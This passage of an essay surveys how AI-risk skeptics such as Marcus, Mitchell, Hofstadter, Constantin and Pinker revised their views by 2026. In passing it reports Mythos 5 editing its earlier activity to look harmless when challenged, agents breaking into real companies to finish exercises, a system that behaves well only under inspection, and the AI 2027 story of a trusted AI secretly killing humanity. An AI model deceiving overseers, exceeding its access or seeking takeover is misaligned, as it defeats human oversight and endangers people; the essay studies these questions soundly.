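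A few days later, in *Sam Altman says trust me*, Marcus (2026) responded to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had said that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war. Marcus argued that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, an estimate based on Hiroshima and the number of warheads, whereas the figures for AI are speculation. Even if the misuse of AI led to another Covid-19, which killed between 19 and 36 million people, the toll would be about a tenth of that of a nuclear war. He was not at all sure that AI would ever attack people on its own, or get very far if it did. In that case, he added, at least 85% of the planet would support closing or even bombing the data centers.

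He was right to ask what the numbers are based on, but he compares only the size of each disaster, not how likely it is. An attack that kills 30 million people has the same expected death toll as a war that kills 300 million if the attack is ten times as likely. A designed pandemic could also be deadlier than a natural one. And he treats AI and nuclear war as separate dangers, although in his own 2023 story AI led to nuclear war.

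In the weeks that followed, Marcus pressed for regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), he argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems do, but that liability is no substitute for rules. He told the PBS presenter Geoff Bennett that the companies' own efforts were not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). On October 5 he went further on Fox Business, warning that AI will cost human lives and that the White House's safety frameworks won't prevent it, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. He distrusted the companies partly because, he wrote, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. He compared self-regulation to letting cigarette companies make their own safety decisions.

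The September headline and the October warning are consistent because they concern harms of different scale. Marcus is almost sure that AI will kill some people and almost sure that it won't kill everybody by 2030, and his low opinion of the systems supports the first view as much as the second. He also thinks that talk of extinction is itself harmful, because each alarm brings the laboratories more investment and so more power. That is hard to test, since investors also had the companies' fast-growing sales as a reason to invest.

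### Mitchell and the measurement problem

In December 2022 Mitchell returned to her disagreement with Russell in an essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Russell had proposed that machines should learn what people want by observing what they do. Mitchell doubted that this would work for kindness, because its meaning depends on the situation far more than the tasks researchers had tried the method on did. She thought a machine would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, which she considered the most important open problem in AI.

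Her criticism of present systems is connected to her views on alignment. If a machine can't yet grasp what kindness is, nobody can yet teach it to be kind. Surprisingly, that is a reason to think alignment is hard, as Bostrom and Russell had been saying.

She instead repeated her 2019 view that people probably couldn't simply insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. She argued that until researchers know what intelligence is and how far it can be separated from the rest of a mind, they can't even define the alignment problem, let alone solve it. This seems too strong. Anthropic didn't need a definition of intelligence to find that its models ignored signs that they were doing harm, or to train a version that did so less. Her objection is stronger against the claim that such fixes will work on a superintelligence.

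In June 2023 Mitchell spoke at a Munk Debate in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined her in opposing the motion, and Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. Bengio had doubted Bostrom's scenario in 2015, but the rapid progress of language models had changed his mind.

Mitchell repeated her case against the climate machine, now calling the error the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", and said that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already doing. LeCun expected people to build future systems with objectives that would keep them under human control. His reason for calm is hard to reconcile with hers, because six months earlier she had written that nobody could easily insert goals into such a machine.

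The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Mitchell and LeCun, who opposed the motion, won because the rules reward the side that changes more minds. A shift of three points is too small to show that either reason was persuasive.

By 2026 Mitchell was talking less about when general AI would arrive and more about how anyone would recognize it. In 2019 she had put it many decades or even centuries away. In March 2026 she told the writer Benjamin Riley that disagreement about timelines and whether scaling would be enough showed how uncertain things were. In the same interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she also softened her view of embodiment. She now called herself agnostic on whether a mind needs a body, though she thought a body made learning more efficient. She still didn't think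 language models had the world models and the capacity for analogy that people use to deal with something new.

Her worries had grown. She said it was disturbing to see old fears come true, including those of Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who warned in the 1960s and 1970s that people would treat programs as human, trust them too much and hand over control in harmful ways. She objected to public figures describing AI systems as sentient, devious or scheming, because politicians believe them and base policy on their claims.

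We can describe a system's behaviour without assuming anything about what goes on inside it. For example, when a person challenged Mythos 5, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which gave that person a false picture. Langosco and colleagues had defined a goal-directed agent by its behaviour for much the same reason. Mitchell's objection is stronger against predictions of what a system will do next. When a person deceives one colleague, we can infer something from his motives about how he will treat others, but nobody knows whether the same inference works for an AI system.

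In August 2026 she discussed this gap on a podcast with the mathematician Steven Strogatz. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure its cognition. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, which also can't explain themselves. She offered six principles for doing this and cited Clever Hans as one cautionary tale.

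So she has kept the first step of the skeptics' argument and made it more general. But a shortage of good measurements weakens the claim that a system understands and the skeptics' claim that general AI is far away equally, since the latter also requires measuring how much is missing.

### Hofstadter and Constantin

Hofstadter shared Mitchell's doubts. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, published in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, one passage he tested described a couple who have everything in pairs, such as his car and her car. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so a translator has to find another way to say whose car is whose. Google's program wrote the equivalent of "his car and his car". Hofstadter argued that it processed text without connecting the words to anything in the world. He made the same complaint about GPT-3 in June 2022, citing its answer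 to his colleague David Bender that the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time in October 2016.

A year later he told Amy Jo Kim, a game designer who hosts a podcast, that the experience was traumatic and that "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing" when such a thing happens. He gave two main reasons. One was that he had thought machines as intelligent as people were very remote, but then computers mastered chess and Go, got better at translation, answered difficult questions in ordinary language and even wrote poetry, at an increasing pace.

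The other reason concerned how the systems work. His books had traced the self to loops, in which a mind represents its own activity and reacts to the representation. In a language model the signals pass through the layers in one direction only, and he found it astonishing that anything resembling thought came out. (There is a loop of a kind, because the model reads each word it has written before it writes the next, but it runs through the text and not through the network.)

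Hofstadter said it was unclear whether AI systems would destroy humanity but certainly conceivable, and that if they didn't, they might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He still criticized some of their writing. In July 2023 he described in *The Atlantic* how a reader had asked GPT-4 to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he thought the result sounded nothing like him.

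Because he had taken the failures as strong evidence that very capable machines were far off, he was right, by Bayes' rule, to change his mind. His fear is less well supported, because he gave reasons to believe that such machines were coming sooner, but not that they would have goals that hurt people. Much of what he dreaded was that people would no longer be the cleverest beings on Earth, which could happen without any violence.

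Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, gave up the same premise but reached a different conclusion. Her April 2023 essay "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" rested on doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence. In *Rethinking AI*, a follow-up that seems to date from mid-2024, she withdrew most of that essay. She no longer had that doubt, and she now expected the industry to create minds as fully intelligent as ours sooner or later.

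She changed her mind mainly because she had misjudged the people involved, not because of a better score on some test. She had assumed that researchers would avoid unfashionable ideas to protect their careers, that nobody would pay for robots trained by AI when chatbots were so much easier, and that anyone insightful enough to get beyond mere scaling would know better than to build a superintelligence. Then the robot maker Figure AI raised $675 million, and Richard Sutton helped to found a company that aims at general AI. She concluded that her old picture of lazy, cliquish institutions left out selection. Individuals may be blinkered, but when a great deal of money awaits whoever builds the most powerful technology, the effective groups win out, and difficulty and expense stop being permanent obstacles.

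This exposes a gap in the third step of the skeptics' argument, unrelated to shortcuts. A forecast that general AI is far off depends partly on how much effort people will make to build it, which no experiment on a trained network can predict.

She kept some of her doubts. She thought a model could master the physical world only by interacting with it, so one trained only on text would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She was willing to bet that no drug would enter clinical trials without some test-tube experiment before the animal tests. She also thought that people and other mammals have an agency that the models of the time lacked. This agency might include awareness of one's own existence, which she believed a machine would need before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources.

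Agents in 2026 worked on a task for ten hours or more and broke into real companies in the process, which is much more agency than she saw. But in Anthropic's four cases they pursued nothing beyond the task, so her doubt about self-protection still stands. Russell argues, however, that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off.

She didn't know what to expect once general AI exists. She used to regard such questions as a kind of theology, but now thought that people might have to answer them by reasoning in advance, although such reasoning is less trustworthy than evidence. She wanted to study, among other questions, whether the market tends to select AI systems that are safe and friendly. She wrote that emotionally she still wasn't worried.

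### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker's argument was always mainly about motivation rather than shortcuts. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he wrote that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence, the ability to find new means to a goal, with wanting something. He argued that humans combine reasoning with a drive to dominate rivals because natural selection is a competition, but that engineers have no reason to build that drive into a machine. He also thought the paperclip story was self-refuting, since it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.

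Pinker expects a smart machine to be safe because he thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power with it. His premise about goals is almost exactly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell rejects. She also expects a smart machine to be safe, but because, in her view, values come with intelligence. At most one of them can be right about how minds work, so their arguments don't strengthen each other.

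Bostrom's answer to Pinker is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a machine can seek power without desiring it for its own sake. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 fit this thesis better than either picture of a machine with desires, because they did it to finish an exercise. On the point about foolish engineers, Anthropic did test Mythos 5 and still released the less cautious version.

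In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that staged debates reward clever lines over truth, and made his case in writing. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He argued first that people who tell such stories treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to people to an omniscient machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

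Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on October 6 that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He accepted that progress will eventually level off, but said nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below human level. He added that abilities go together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and the AI systems that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

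Alexander also criticized Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome the failures that Marcus was collecting. In 2023 he noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". OpenAI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model slightly beyond GPT-6. The forecasts were bad, but Alexander was a little unfair to say that Pinker found any improvement implausible at every stage. In 2023 Pinker doubted only that improvement would be exponential, and in 2022 he had admitted that large networks refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

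The evidence that abilities go together is weaker for machines than Alexander suggests. Phone cameras and batteries have both improved every few years, so the phones with the best cameras also have the best batteries, although neither causes the other. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-6 has the same problem, because the later model had more of everything. Comparing models from the same month that cost about the same to train would be more informative. But Alexander is right that new generations of models, unlike new cameras, often improve at tasks nobody specifically trained them for.

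Pinker's best point is that an AI would need to experiment. This need, which also distinguishes testing a drug from practising Go, would slow a takeover and give people a chance to notice it. It wouldn't make a takeover impossible, since people also learn by experiment and still came to dominate every other large animal.

Pinker replied at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with the ending of AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander helped write in 2025. In it, an AI that people believe to be safe helps cure most diseases and end poverty. In mid-2030 it quietly infects nearly everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The story is one attempt to explain a route to extinction, which Marcus says nobody has done properly. It also gets around his point about bombing data centers,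 because nobody in the story wants to bomb them until it is too late. A detailed story can still be very unlikely, since every added detail also has to come true.

Pinker remarked that 2027, the year AI 2027 had given as most likely, was only about six weeks away. This criticism is slightly misplaced, because the killing in the story happens in 2030 and the most likely single year can still be an unlikely one. Pinker partly conceded the second point when he noted that the median forecasts behind the scenario were later.

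Pinker had a stronger case against Alexander's odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him calling such figures "moods with decimal points". They have no track record, and two equally informed people can differ by a factor of ten without either being able to show that the other is wrong. But "preposterous" is also an estimate, of nearly zero, and it has no better track record. If nobody can calculate the chance of extinction, we can't be sure that it is below 1%.

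Robbins, who wrote a mock verdict in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, pointed out that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants a ban. She thought their only real disagreement was about the nature of the machine. That disagreement still affects what a regulator should look for. Rules against misuse and careless engineering may be enough if Pinker is right, but if Alexander is right, a government also has to prepare for a system that behaves well under inspection because it has learned what the inspectors want.

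Pinker continued with the same themes in late November on Michael Shermer's podcast. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists questions for the episode, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the odds of extinction come from. Neither question is about whether today's systems cheat on tests.

### Dates, grounds and worry

A skeptic can stop believing that general AI is far off, find another reason to think a catastrophe unlikely, or become more worried. The five writers show that each of these can happen without the others, though people often report them as the same change of mind.

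| Writer | When general AI will come | Reason now for doubting a machine takeover | Worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Not soon, but presumably eventually | No motive yet, and no explained route to extinction | Higher, about misuse and careless companies |
| Mitchell | Very uncertain | Values develop along with intelligence | Higher, about trust and lost control |
| Hofstadter | Possibly soon | None | Much higher |
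| Constantin | Sooner or later | Machines lack agency and need physical experiments | Little, but undecided |
| Pinker | Gives no date | Intelligence has limits and brings no wish to dominate | Real dangers, but not extinction |

Hofstadter and Constantin have clearly abandoned the view that human-level AI is far off. The change frightened Hofstadter but not Constantin, because the timing affects only how soon the question of control becomes urgent. Mitchell has moved part of the way, from expecting human-level AI to take many decades to treating its timing as an open question.

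Marcus's reasons for doubting catastrophic risk have changed. In 2018 he set the apocalypse aside as science fiction "for now", without giving an argument. In 2026 he asks what would motivate the machine and how it would kill everyone, and those questions would remain even if superintelligence arrived next year. Mitchell and Pinker already had reasons of this kind before ChatGPT, so better language models did less to change their minds. To persuade them, you would have to show them a capable system with bad goals.

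Marcus grew more worried, though his AI timeline hardly changed, because he sees the systems as unreliable. He would probably worry less about AI in hospitals and banks if it stopped taking shortcuts. Hofstadter, by contrast, became afraid because AI was making far fewer of its old mistakes.
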